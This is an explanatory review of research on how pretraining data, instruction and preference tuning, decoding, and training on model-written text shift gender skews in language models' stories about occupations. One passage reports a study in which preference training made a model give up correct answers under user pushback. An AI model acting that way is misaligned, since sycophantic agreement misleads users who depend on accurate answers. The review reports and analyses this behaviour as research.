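| | Average distance from an even split | Average change in women's share from Dolma (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 0.25 | – |
| Base model | 0.35 | −8.5 |
| After instruction tuning | 0.21 | +10.5 |
| After preference training | 0.25 | +27.1 |

The base model was therefore more skewed than the training text, with an average distance from an even split of 0.35, compared with 0.25 in the text. Most of the increase came from a shift towards men. Almost all the occupations already leaned male, so lowering women's share by 8.5 percentage points moved the average about 0.085 further from an even split.

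The last row shows that, after preference training, the model was exactly as far from an even split as Dolma, but its skew often favoured women. Someone who looked only at the distance, and not the direction, could conclude that the training had changed nothing.

Women's share of each occupation in the base model's output correlated strongly with their share in Dolma. The type of prompt and the decoding settings together explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share. Thaler and colleagues conclude that these choices made little practical difference.

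That conclusion may be too strong for decoding, because temperature could have a noticeable effect and still explain only a small percentage of the variation. One of the four settings was a temperature of 0.7, which by the usual rule would lower a 30% share to 23%. If women's share varies between occupations with a standard deviation of 20 points, a fall of 7 points in a quarter of the runs would explain only about 2% of the total variation.

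### Did the base model amplify the skew?

Thaler and colleagues conclude that the model amplified the bias in its training text, Dolma, although they call the effect slight in one place and significant in another. But the comparison is flawed because they counted differently in the training text and the output. In Dolma, they counted every gendered word in a sentence that names the occupation, while in the output they counted whole texts, and only those whose gendered words were all of one gender.

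The rule for the output can create a skew by itself. Suppose each gendered word has a probability *p* of being female, independently of the others, and a text contains *n* such words. Among the texts that the rule keeps, the female share is

pⁿ / [pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ]

If *p* is 0.3 and a text has three gendered words, the probability is 0.027 that all three are female and 0.343 that all three are male. The rule discards the other 63% of texts. All-female texts make up about 7% of those it keeps (0.027 / 0.370), although 30% of the gendered words are female.

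| Gendered words per text | Female share of words | Female share of texts kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 16% |
| 3 | 30% | 7% |

The effect would be much smaller in real texts because their gendered words are not independent. A text about a plumber often follows one person, so if the first pronoun is "she", the next ones are probably "she" or "her". If every text mentioned only one person, the rule would discard nothing and women's share would stay at 30%.

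The truth is probably somewhere in between. If a fifth of the texts contained three independent words and the rest each followed one person, women's share would fall from 30% to 28%. If half the texts contained three independent words, it would fall to 24%. To produce the whole drop of 8.5 points, about 62% of the texts would have to contain them, which seems high for short texts about a single worker.

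The rule could also remove a larger share of the texts about one gender than about the other. Suppose 40% of the texts about female workers also mention a man, such as a husband, and 20% of the texts about male workers also mention a woman. Discarding these texts would reduce women's share from 30% to 24%, even though every text follows one main character. If texts about men mentioned the other gender more often, women's share would rise instead.

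The count in Dolma has a different weakness. "The engineer thanked his mother" adds one male word and one female word, so the engineer counts as half female. Sentences like this make male occupations look less male in the training text. The researchers would discard the same sentence from the output under their rule for mixed texts.

Dolma also contains many sentences unlike the prompts, the same problem that inflated measured amplification in image generators.

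These differences could explain much of the 8.5-point gap, but nobody has measured how much. The simplest check would be to split the generated texts into sentences and count their gendered words exactly as was done for Dolma. This would need only the texts that the researchers had already generated, including the ones they discarded.

A better test would also compare similar situations. Researchers could search Dolma for passages that begin like the prompts and do not indicate the worker's gender, then find the first pronoun that refers to the worker. They could do the same with texts sampled from the base model at a temperature of 1. If 25% of these pronouns were "she" in Dolma and 18% in the output, the model would have amplified the skew, and the output method could not be the cause. If both figures were 25%, the apparent amplification would have come from the counting method.

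### The tuned versions

The single-gender rule also affects the results for the tuned models. It tends to exaggerate the majority gender, so where most gendered words are female, it would make the output look even more female. But it cannot turn a male majority into a female one if the words are independent or each text follows one person.

To explain the move towards women, Thaler and colleagues examined the data used for tuning. In the Tulu data, which provided the example answers, 61% of the gendered words near occupations were male and 39% female. Computing and mathematics was the most male sector, at 72%, while installation and repair was 52% female.

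The size of the first change fits this explanation. With an average distance of 0.25 and few female-leaning occupations, women's average share in Dolma must be a little over 25%. Adding 10.5 points gives a figure in the high thirties, close to the 39% in the tuning data. The match could be a coincidence, because the two figures come from different counts.

The second change is harder to explain. The preference data, UltraFeedback, pairs accepted answers with rejected ones, and training makes the accepted answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. Both sets leaned male, with an average imbalance of 12.8% for the accepted answers and 20.4% for the rejected ones. Imitating the accepted answers alone would therefore still give a male majority. Thaler and colleagues suggest that learning to avoid the rejected answers may have pushed the model further towards women. They did not retrain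 the model with the difference in imbalance removed, so this remains a hypothesis.

The changes also varied widely between sectors.

| Change in women's share from Dolma (points) | Base model | Instruction tuning | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and social science | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
| Architecture and engineering | −7.1 | +20.7 | +50.9 |
| Healthcare practitioners | −12.6 | +19.1 | +37.0 |
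| Cleaning | +2.7 | +11.2 | +29.3 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | −15.7 | +5.5 | +24.4 |
| Construction and extraction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |

In Dolma, women's share was about 19% in architecture and engineering and 13% in construction. With the changes in the table, these shares would be about 70% and 23% after preference training. Both would rise, but the gap between them would grow from 6 points to 47. *Generating the Modal Worker* describes a similar division, with more women in professional jobs and more men in manual ones.

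de Vassimon Manela, Errington and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotype and Skew*, had already found that these two kinds of bias can move in opposite directions. They call a model's overall preference for one gender "skew" and its tendency to match pronouns to stereotyped jobs "stereotype". A model that uses "he" for everyone has a large skew but no stereotype. Among BERT and similar models, those with less skew tended to have more stereotype, and one correction that reduced the skew made the stereotype worse.

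It is also unclear how much of the change in OLMo came from tuning, because the base and tuned models were given different prompts. The base model continued sentences about a worker, while the tuned models wrote profiles of a specific person, often a suitable candidate for a job. Asking for profiles could produce more women even if tuning had not changed what the model had learned. Giving both kinds of model the same prompts would separate the effect of tuning from that of the prompts, at least where the base model can produce usable answers.

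## How instruction and preference training change the balance

Both tuned versions of the first OLMo wrote about more women than its base version did, and many recent chatbots write about a larger share of women than the workforce contains. One explanation is that post-training makes models write about women more often. Checking this requires copies of the same model from before and after each post-training stage, along with the data used in that stage.

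### The stages of post-training

The Allen Institute for AI has released all of this for OLMo 3, a newer family of models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe three stages for the version that answers directly, without writing out its reasoning first:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, also called instruction tuning, the model learns to predict example answers to about 2.15 million prompts. Where the examples came from older models such as GPT-3.5, the developers replaced them with answers from GPT-4.1.
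2. In preference training, the model learns from about 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers.
3. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A program can check the answers to mathematics and coding tasks, while another language model judges general chat.

### A comparison with GPT-2

Chen and colleagues' study of story openings is the best-known evidence that newer models favour women. Their prompt asked for the main character's full name, and they inferred gender from it because a pronoun might refer to somebody else and some stories were in the first person. This method agreed with their own labels for 98.77% of 3,000 sampled stories. Across the ten models, women were the main characters in at least 80% of the stories for 35 of the 106 occupations, while men reached that level for only 5. All ten models' rankings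 of the occupations were closer to people's stereotypes than to American employment figures.

Chen and colleagues suspect that instruction and preference training caused the surplus of women. To check, they gave the same task to GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI built before such training was common, and found men in 82% of its stories. This fits their explanation, but GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in size, age and training text, any of which could have caused the difference. A fairer test would compare a model with its own base version.

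### Four versions of one model

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) made that comparison in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*. They tested four checkpoints, or saved copies, of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model: the base model and the model after each of the three stages.

The researchers started with 284 job titles from earlier research on word embeddings. They removed titles that are not ordinary jobs, such as "retiree" and "assassin", and any that appeared fewer than 500 times in the fine-tuning data. From the remaining 84 they chose 15, ranging from carpenter to secretary. Each prompt gave a worker's occupation, mentioned whether the person had been to university, and asked for a story of up to 300 words. In one setting, the prompt also stated the worker's gender. In the other, it told the model to fill in missing details, such as name, gender and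 ethnicity. Repeated sampling at four temperatures produced 9,600 stories in each setting.

A separate language model, Flan-T5 XL, then labelled each worker as male, female or of unstated gender. When the prompt had stated a gender, the label matched it in 90.5% of stories and was the opposite gender in 5.5%. Counting pronouns would have missed many workers, since 15.9% of these stories were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns.

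When the prompt did not specify a gender, every later checkpoint wrote about women more often than the base model did. Gadhia and colleagues report the odds, meaning the number of female workers divided by the number of male workers. These odds were 2.31 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning.

The factor of 3.14 multiplies the odds that a worker is a woman, not the share of women. If half of the base model's workers in an occupation are women, the odds are 1. After supervised fine-tuning, the odds are 2.31, and the share of women is 2.31 / 3.31, or 70%. The table applies the three factors to other starting points.

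| Women in the base model's stories | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| 30% | 50% | 54% | 57% |
| 50% | 70% | 73% | 76% |
| 90% | 95% | 96% | 97% |

The same factor adds 27 percentage points to an occupation that starts at 30% women and only 4 to one that starts at 2%. The model could therefore write about many more women overall while its carpenters and mechanics stayed overwhelmingly male. Across all the checkpoints, the odds that a carpenter was a woman were 0.006 times the odds for an artist, and the odds for a mechanic were 0.016 times those for an artist. If 80% of the artists are women, then about 2% of the carpenters and 6% of the mechanics are. Except in the most male-dominated occupations, the model wrote about women more often than American employment figures would suggest, and the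 gap grew with each stage.

Gadhia and colleagues conclude that post-training raised the share of women across occupations without widening the gaps between them, and left the base model's stereotypes in place. The odds ratios can't fully establish this, because the statistical model behind them applies one factor per training stage to all occupations. It would give a single average factor even if training had doubled the odds of a nurse being female and quadrupled the odds for an engineer.

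The increase over the base model is solid, because the 95% confidence intervals for all three factors lie well above 1. It is less certain that every stage contributed, because the intervals overlap heavily, running from 1.72 to 3.11 after supervised fine-tuning and from 2.14 to 4.62 after reinforcement learning. Most of the change happened by the end of the first stage. A 2026 study by Bhatia and colleagues, which Gadhia and colleagues cite, found that supervised fine-tuning also caused most of the change in the values that models express, while preference training added little.

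### Less varied stories about women

Gadhia and colleagues also measured how much the content varied between stories written from the same prompt, for stories with a stated gender. In the base model, stories about women were slightly more varied than those about men, by 0.23 standard deviations. Post-training made stories about men more varied by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations, depending on the stage. For stories about women, the increase was 0.27 standard deviations after supervised fine-tuning and indistinguishable from zero after the later stages.

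Added together, these figures mean that the tuned models' stories about men were 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations more varied than their stories about women, a reversal of the original difference. A model can therefore write about women more often and still write less varied stories about them. The pattern largely disappeared when the model chose the gender itself, which Gadhia and colleagues do not explain.

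### Looking for the cause in the data

If the fine-tuning examples were mostly about women, the shift would be ordinary data bias. To check this, Gadhia and colleagues counted the gendered words in the supervised fine-tuning set and found 2,412,130 female words and 2,239,724 male ones, so 52% were female. They also used a classifier to label the gender of people mentioned in the set who worked in the 15 occupations, and most of the occupations leaned male.

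Neither count explains the shift. A factor of 1.077 would move a share of 50% to only 52%, while supervised fine-tuning moved it to 70%. If the model had simply imitated a data set that was 52% female, an occupation that was already 60% female in the base model's stories should have become less female.

The counts are too crude to rule out the data as the source of the extra skew, so they don't establish that the training procedure created it, which would make it algorithmic bias. They cover all 2.1 million examples, including the ones about code and mathematics, when the examples most relevant to a story about a worker are other stories and profiles. The word lists also contain "king", "lord" and "miss" but no first names, so a first-person story by an engineer called Elena could teach the model to name engineers Elena without adding to the female count.

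More seriously, the occupation labels came from a classifier that was run on the users' messages and not the answers, whereas fine-tuning usually trains a model to predict only the answers. If a user asked for a story about a mechanic and the example answer described a woman, the label would not reflect her.

Gadhia and colleagues also left some relevant text out of their count. According to Ettinger and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning for this version of OLMo 3 started from a model that the developers had already fine-tuned on examples of step-by-step reasoning. The count did not include the words in those examples.

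Finally, the base model and the tuned models received different prompts, as in the study of the first OLMo. The base model continued a text that ended with words such as "The carpenter is", while the tuned models followed an instruction to write a story. The largest jump in the results occurs where the prompts changed, so the change may explain part of it. The tuned models all received the same prompts, and the odds of a female worker rose by a factor of only 1.36 (3.14 / 2.31) between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

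### A base model that already favoured women

Post-training also can't explain the skew in OLMo 3's base model, which gave women a larger share than American employment figures do in nearly all of the 84 candidate occupations. The first OLMo's base model had skewed in the opposite direction.

One possible reason is that the OLMo 3 base model had already seen the kind of text that post-training uses, which base models traditionally had not. Ettinger and colleagues describe a middle phase of training on 100 billion tokens, in which they deliberately included instruction data and examples of written-out reasoning. Nobody has tested whether this caused the lean towards women, and the prompts may also have contributed, since they told the model to supply a gender. It is also unclear whether the base model amplified a skew, because there is no count of the gendered words in its main training text.

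### How a mild preference becomes a rule

There is a theoretical reason to expect preference training to exaggerate. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, analysed reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind the first ChatGPT. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to give each answer a score r that fits those choices. If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the scores should satisfy

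exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 0.6

Training then adjusts the language model to maximise

average reward − β × (distance from the reference model)

The reference model is the language model as it was before this stage, and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. With no penalty at all, the best strategy is always to give the answer with the highest score, even if people prefer it by only 51 to 49. With the penalty, the best probability for each answer is proportional to

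(probability in the reference model) × exp(r/β)

For a choice between two answers, this becomes

new odds = (reference odds) × (preference odds)^(1/β)

Suppose the two answers are stories about an engineer that differ only in the engineer's gender. The reference model writes each equally often, and 60% of people prefer the one about a woman, so the reference odds are 1 and the preference odds are 1.5. At β = 1, the trained model writes about a woman 60% of the time. At β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58, so it writes about a woman roughly 98% of the time. The calculation is the same as for a low temperature, but training builds the result into the model's probabilities, so sampling at a temperature of 1 will not undo it.

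| Women in the reference model's stories | People who prefer the story about a woman | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 12% | 60% | 17% | 23% | 89% |
| 12% | 50% | 12% | 12% | 12% |

In the second row, a mild preference turns a strongly male skew into a strongly female one when β is small. In the third row, people have no preference, and the model keeps its original skew. Xiao and colleagues regard both the reference model's skew and a β other than 1 as algorithmic bias, because their effects remain even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. They use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the less popular answer practically disappears.

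Real training need not go this far, because developers often stop before the model reaches the optimum. Stopping early reduces the bias, but training still moves the model toward the same optimum. Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge that reward models are often inaccurate, and that a β other than 1 may then help by correcting the scale of the reward scores.

Their remedy replaces the penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that training maximises the average of

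r − log(probability of the answer)

The best probabilities are then proportional to exp(r), which gives 60:40 in the example whatever the reference model's probabilities were. But the old penalty also kept the model close to ordinary language. Without it, a version of Llama 2 sometimes repeated the word "thank" over and over. The practical version therefore applies the new term only to answers that are reasonably likely under the reference model, and keeps the old penalty for the rest. In tests, this reduced the mismatch between the language model's preferences and the reward model's by 29% for Llama 2 and 41% for OPT-1.3B, a smaller model.

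The argument is general, and none of these experiments tested gender. It also assumes that the people or programs comparing answers have a relevant preference, but nobody has shown that they favour stories about women. A judge usually compares whole answers that differ in many ways besides a character's gender. Matching the preferences isn't obviously the right goal either, since a 60% preference for one story doesn't imply that 60% of fictional engineers should be women.

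### Habits of the models that write the data

The preferences in modern training data often come from other models. For about half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, the developers paired an answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, with one from a much smaller model, Qwen3 0.6B, and assumed without judging either that the large model's answer was better. Any consistent difference between the two models then becomes a preference, intended or not.

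Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked OLMo 3 7B factual questions and then objected to its correct answers. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after preference training. Yet the preference data contained no clear examples of this behaviour. Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and in those the user was usually asking for a legitimate update.

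The increase came from the difference between the two Qwen models, since the larger one gave in 22.5 times as often as the smaller. When Blank and colleagues trained a model only on pairs from these two, it gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels, so that the smaller model's answers counted as better, it gave in 0.6% of the time. Training the model to imitate the preferred answers, without using the rejected ones, produced less than half of the increase.

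They did not study gender, but the same process could affect it. Suppose the large model writes about women in 55% of its stories and the small one in 45%, and the stories are otherwise alike. Half of the stories in the preference data are then about women, so a count of gendered words would show nothing unusual. But a story about a woman is more likely to be the preferred one. At β = 1, the formula for the optimum takes a model that writes equally often about women and men to 60% women, a higher share than in the stories of either the large or the small model. This would also fit Thaler and colleagues' suggestion that the rejected answers pushed the first OLMo further towards women.

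Most of the rise in OLMo 3 came before preference training, which can therefore explain only the later part. The most plausible source of the rise during supervised fine-tuning is GPT-4.1, which wrote many of the example answers. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the closely related GPT-4o wrote mostly about women. If GPT-4.1 does the same, OLMo 3 could have learned the pattern from its answers, and the shift would be data bias that the word counts did not detect. Researchers could test this by labelling the gender of the workers in the example answers, including gender implied by names, and then repeating the fine-tuning with the genders balanced.

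### Tasks with and without the shift

Other studies of how models treat workers have mostly found a lean towards women. Gadhia and colleagues cite a 2025 master's thesis by Konstantina Timoleon, in which both proprietary and open models wrote about more women than Swiss employment figures suggest. They also cite JobFair, a 2024 test in which commercial models ranked women's résumés higher in several industries.

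Two results from other tasks conflict with this. GPT-4o favoured male pronouns in Sabir and Sharma's sentences, and the chatbots that Finkley and colleagues tested wrote mostly about male animals when they chose a gender. All of these models had been through post-training. If post-training simply made female words more likely, it should have done so when the chatbots wrote about animals too.

The results would better fit a narrower habit, such as giving invented workers women's names. Chen and colleagues asked for a name, and the prompts for OLMo 3 suggested one. Once a story introduces an engineer as Elena, the pronouns follow from the name. A preference for a few popular names could therefore make most of a model's engineers women without changing how it completes a sentence about an unnamed engineer.

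## When models are trained on text written by models

OLMo 3 learned partly from answers that GPT-4.1 wrote. Developers often use model-written text on purpose because it lets them build large training sets quickly. They also collect it by accident when they gather web text that includes translations or stories written by models. Either way, a skew that one model added through algorithmic bias becomes data bias in the next model's training set.

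### How a skew builds up

Suppose 30% of the pronouns for engineers in human text are "she". The first model trains only on human text, and each later model trains on half human text and half output from the previous model. Each model gives "she" a probability 4 percentage points below the word's share in its training text, and the sentences contain no other clues to gender. The table shows the percentage of "she" under two output methods.

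| Model | Training text (sampling) | Output (sampling) | Training text (likelier pronoun) | Output (likelier pronoun) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 26 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | 28 | 24 | 15 | 0 |
| 3 | 27 | 23 | 15 | 0 |
| 4 | 26.5 | 22.5 | 15 | 0 |
| Long run | 26 | 22 | 15 | 0 |

With sampling, the output of model 2 is 6 points below human text. A researcher who compared that output with model 2's training text would find 4 points of amplification and classify the other 2 as data bias, although model 1 had added them. Over further rounds, the gap from human text levels off near 8 points, because each new batch of human text raises the share of "she" again. Without human text, the share would fall by 4 points every round and reach zero with the eighth model.

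If the models always choose the more likely pronoun, "she" disappears from their output immediately. Human text keeps "she" at 15% of the training text, but the models still never choose it because "he" is more likely.

A model that learned the proportions perfectly and sampled at a temperature of 1 would keep the share at 30% on average. At a temperature of 0.9, the share would fall to 28% after one round, and to 19% after five rounds if each model learned only from the previous one's output.

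### A limit on the drift

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out when such a process stays under control. Their set-up has three steps:

1. A model learns from examples that people have labelled.
2. People label *m* new examples themselves and use the model to label another *k*.
3. Developers retrain the model on everything collected so far, and steps 2 and 3 repeat.

The inputs, such as the photographs people take, stay the same in kind, and only the labels can drift. Taori and Hashimoto measure the drift as the difference between the model's output and the original human data, in either direction. If a model's output never differs from its own training data by more than δ on average, the drift cannot exceed

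(m + k)/m × δ

In the example with engineers, *m* equals *k* and δ is 4 points, so the limit is 8 points. If models wrote 80% of the new text, the limit would be 20 points. The result assumes that δ does not grow as the data set gets larger.

Sampling helps because it keeps δ no larger than the error in the learned probabilities. In an example from Taori and Hashimoto, two thirds of the women in a set of health-care pictures are nurses and one third are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two groups. A model that chooses labels by sampling labels two thirds of the new pictures as nurses, so the next training set keeps the same proportions, whereas a model that always picks the most likely label labels them all as nurses.

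Some classifiers stay close to the original proportions without sampling. Earlier research suggests that networks that fit their training data exactly, including the exceptions, can also reproduce its proportions. In a test with small images, half of them showing dogs, the share of "dog" predictions rose by only 0.8 percentage points after 90 rounds in which the model labelled 80% of the new images.

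### Labelled pictures and toxic sentences

The gender experiment had much worse results. It used imSitu, the image collection on which Zhao and colleagues had found that a model over-predicted women as cooks. Taori and Hashimoto began with 20,000 pictures and added 5,000 per round, with the current model labelling either 80% or 50% of the new ones.

For activities in which 60% to 80% of the people were women, the average was 70% in the human labels and 90% in the initial model's predictions. After 16 rounds, the predicted share had risen to 97% when the model labelled most of the new pictures and 95% when it labelled half. For activities that began at 20% to 40% female, the predicted share of women fell below 10% within 16 rounds. The predictions therefore moved towards both extremes, with no overall shift towards one gender.

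For the female-leaning activities, however, most of the change came before any feedback. The initial model, trained only on human labels, was already 20 points too high, and 16 rounds of feedback added another 5 to 7. Extra human labels made little difference, much as in the example where models always choose the more likely pronoun. With δ at 20 points, the formula's limit on drift is at least 40 points, which is too loose to be useful here because it would take the share past 100%.

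The language experiment concerned toxicity and repetition, not gender. Taori and Hashimoto trained GPT-2 to complete sentences from the web, many of them offensive, and fed its completions back as training data for 13 rounds. The model wrote 80% of the new completions. They tracked repetition by counting quotation marks, which filled much of the repetitive text.

| | Nucleus sampling | Beam search |
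|---|---|---|
| Toxic completions, start → end | 14.5% → 14.5% | 14.5% → 11.5% |
| Quotation marks per completion, start → end | 0.4 → 0.6 | 2.5 → 5.7 |

Sampling was more stable on both measures, but stable output can still be far from the human data. Of the original completions, 23% were toxic, and the sampled text was well below that level from the start. With beam search, quotation marks increased by more than the predicted limit, probably because the researchers had to estimate δ from the first model alone.

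Training the model for five times as long, so that it overfitted, also stabilised beam search. The final count of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8, but 25% of the overfitted model's five-word sequences came straight from its training data, compared with 11% before.

This experiment did not test whether pronouns behave like the quotation marks, but they may well, since beam search also favours the more common pronoun in translation.

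### When a group disappears

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) studied chains of models that learn from one another's output, using only images. In some chains, each image generator learned from the previous generator's images, and each classifier from the previous classifier's labels. One dataset was CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, 42% of them labelled male. In a chain without fresh human data, men disappeared from the generated images within ten generations.

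The larger group does not always take over. About 51% of the celebrities in the original images were labelled "attractive", but the generated faces converged on "unattractive". In another dataset, with nearly equal numbers of women and men, that balance roughly held, but the image quality deteriorated. The result depends on the generator's mistakes as well as the starting proportions.

Words can also disappear by chance, because each generation of models learns from a limited sample. Suppose a model reproduces the word frequencies in its training data exactly, and uses a feminine job title in one of every 1,000 sentences on average. There is still a 37% chance that 1,000 new sentences won't contain the title. If they don't, a model trained only on those sentences cannot learn it, and neither can its successors unless human text containing it is added to their training data.

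Wyllie and colleagues also found that the drift is easy to miss. Over 40 generations of classifiers for coloured digits, accuracy on the original data fell by 10–15%. But when they scored each classifier against its predecessor's labels, it was almost 100% accurate and seemed to treat the groups equally. Measuring drift across a whole chain of language models therefore requires using the original human text as the baseline.

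Not every image experiment found amplification. *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (2024) gradually replaced the pictures in two collections with ones from Stable Diffusion, and the biases of models trained on these collections changed inconsistently. The larger collection had about 3 million pictures, roughly 1/130 of the number used to train the original CLIP model, so the result may not hold at full scale.

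### Gender and occupations in text

Most of the evidence on feedback loops is about pictures, and the main language experiment measured toxicity. Tests with back-translated text are closer to the subject, but they measured vocabulary. In the most direct test, reported in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained a language model on biographies it had written of people in different professions.

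The experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and 27,752 human biographies divided equally among 28 professions. After training on these, the model wrote a new set, trained on it, and repeated the process for five rounds. In the "seeded" version, it continued the first 30 tokens of each human biography, so it wrote about half of the text. In the "prompted" version, it was given three human biographies and wrote a complete new one.

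After each round, the model read human-written biographies it had not trained on and chose between the correct profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. For each of the 28 professions, the researchers took the difference in accuracy between biographies of men and of women. They squared these differences, averaged them and took the square root, so that differences in opposite directions could not cancel out.

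| Gap in accuracy (points) | Human text only | Seeded | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the human biographies | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| One more round | 12.6 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| Two | 11.3 | 15.4 | 18.8 |
| Three | 12.4 | 15.9 | 15.6 |
| Four | 12.6 | 20.4 | 13.9 |
| Five | – | 19.4 | 13.5 |

The gap did not grow when the model kept training on human text, which suggests that the model-written text caused the increase. In the seeded version, the model's advantage in recognising female nurses over male ones grew from 9 to 43 points. In other versions, the model restarted each round from the same early copy of itself, so only the text could carry a skew forward. The gap still ended at 17.9 points with seeded text and 18.9 with prompted text.

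The prompted version's return to 13.5 is probably not a recovery, because by then the model scored 24.6% on a four-option general-knowledge test, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

The results are also noisy. In one of the versions with restarts, the gap for nurses went from 8 points to 49 and then to 12 in consecutive rounds. On a separate test, the seeded model's preference for stereotyped sentences fell slightly, from 57.8% to 55.6%.

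Proskurina and colleagues measured errors and did not report gender shares, such as how many of the invented nurses were women. The experiment therefore cannot show whether those shares moved further from the human text each round. They could hardly have changed in the seeded version, because the opening words often included "he" or "she".

In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) measured stereotypes in model-written text but never retrained the model. They gave Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, 50 instructions such as "Describe the responsibilities of a nurse" and had it write five new instructions from each. After three rounds, they had 6,250 instructions.

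One measure was the share of instructions whose embeddings were much closer to those of typical "male" instructions than typical "female" ones, or the reverse. This share rose from 8.0% to 10.9% in the set that began with the least bias, and fell from 18.0% to 13.4% and from 27.3% to 20.3% in the other two. The researchers conclude that the text moves towards the model's own level of bias, about 11–13%.

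That is plausible, but the most biased set was still far from this level after three rounds. A simpler count of stereotyped pairings of pronouns and jobs gave a different result, rising from 20% to 34% in the least biased set and staying at about 54% in the most biased one. Retraining would also change the model's tendencies, so the level it drifts towards could change.

### What keeps the loop from running away

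Fresh human text is the best-supported safeguard. Taori and Hashimoto's formula includes it directly, and an even mix of real and generated data greatly slowed the decline in Wyllie and colleagues' experiments. But adding more human data cannot prevent exaggeration when a model strongly exaggerates even purely human data, as with imSitu.

Filtering out model-written text would also work if developers could recognise it. According to Taori and Hashimoto, Google researchers began watermarking the company's machine translations because they worried about training on them later.

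Filtering out stereotypes is less reliable. Kattamuri and colleagues removed strongly stereotyped instructions, then trained a simple classifier on the rest to predict gender associations. Its bias score, the difference between the probabilities it assigned to "male" and "female", fell from 0.424 to 0.241 for the least biased starting set, rose from 0.140 to 0.278 for the middle set, and did not change for the most biased one. Adding gender-swapped copies worked much better, reducing the average score from 0.207 to 0.018. This is expected, because swapping gives the classifier similar numbers of male and female examples.

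Wyllie and colleagues instead chose each batch of training pictures to make the groups as equal as possible. This kept more men in the celebrity pictures, but the numbers of men and women remained unequal because the generators were also deteriorating.

Post-training could counteract a male skew, since many chatbots write about more women than human text probably does. Chen and colleagues found this at the models' default settings, which most people use, so published chatbot stories may well include more women too. If women are 25% of the engineers in human text and 60% in chatbot stories, they would be 32% of the engineers in a collection that is one-fifth chatbot text.

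But the push can also build up over generations of models. Gadhia and colleagues found that post-training roughly tripled the odds that a worker in OLMo 3's stories was a woman. Suppose post-training did this in every generation, and half of each later training set came from the previous chatbot. If women made up 30% of engineers in human text, the first chatbot would make 56% of its engineers women, the second 69%, and later ones would approach 78%.

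## What happens when only the data or only the algorithm is changed

A remedy for gender bias can also test what causes it. If balancing the training data removes a skew, the data contributed to it. If the skew remains after balancing, or shrinks when only the output method changes, something other than the data probably contributed too.

Neither inference is conclusive, because the causes interact. Suppose 30% of the pronouns for engineers in a training text are "she", and a model learns this share exactly. The table shows the percentage of "she" in the model's output at two temperatures.

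| | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 16 | 30 |
| Balanced text | 50 | 50 |

At a temperature of 0.5, the original model is 34 points below an even split. Raising the temperature removes 14 of those points without any change to the text, so the low temperature added 14 and the other 20 came from the text. Balancing the text removes all 34, because the low temperature then has no skew to exaggerate. That result alone would make the data look like the only cause. A developer could also remove all 34 points at the output step by forcing every second story to have a female engineer, which would make the algorithm look like the only cause.

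The choice of test data can also distort measurements of bias. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) trained a model to predict people's professions from their biographies. For each profession, they compared women's share of the training data with the gap in precision between women and men. Precision for nurses, for example, is the proportion of people labelled "nurse" who are nurses. The correlation was 0.71 on the original test set and −0.89 on a test set with equal numbers of women and men in each profession. The model and its training data were the same in both tests, but the correlation reversed because precision depends on how common a profession is among the women and men being tested.

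### Swapping genders in the training text

Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of sentences with the genders swapped, so a text that contains "he is an engineer" also gets "she is an engineer". Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* on systems that work out which words refer to the same person. In the training data, more than 80% of the people referred to by gendered pronouns were male, and mentions of men were more than twice as likely as mentions of women to include a job title.

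The researchers first replaced names with codes such as "E1", because swapping only the pronoun in "John went to his house" would leave a man's name with "her". They then swapped gendered words such as "he" and "mother" for their opposites and trained the systems on both the swapped and unswapped text. They tested the systems on WinoBias, a set of sentences they created, which later studies used to test compressed models. For the harder type of sentence, the table shows how much better a neural system did on sentences that match stereotypes than on sentences that don't.

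| Changes | Gap in F1 score (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 26.6 |
| Names replaced | 21.3 |
| Names replaced, word embeddings with less gender bias | 7.9 |
| Names replaced, gender-swapped copies | 5.9 |
| All three | 1.1 |

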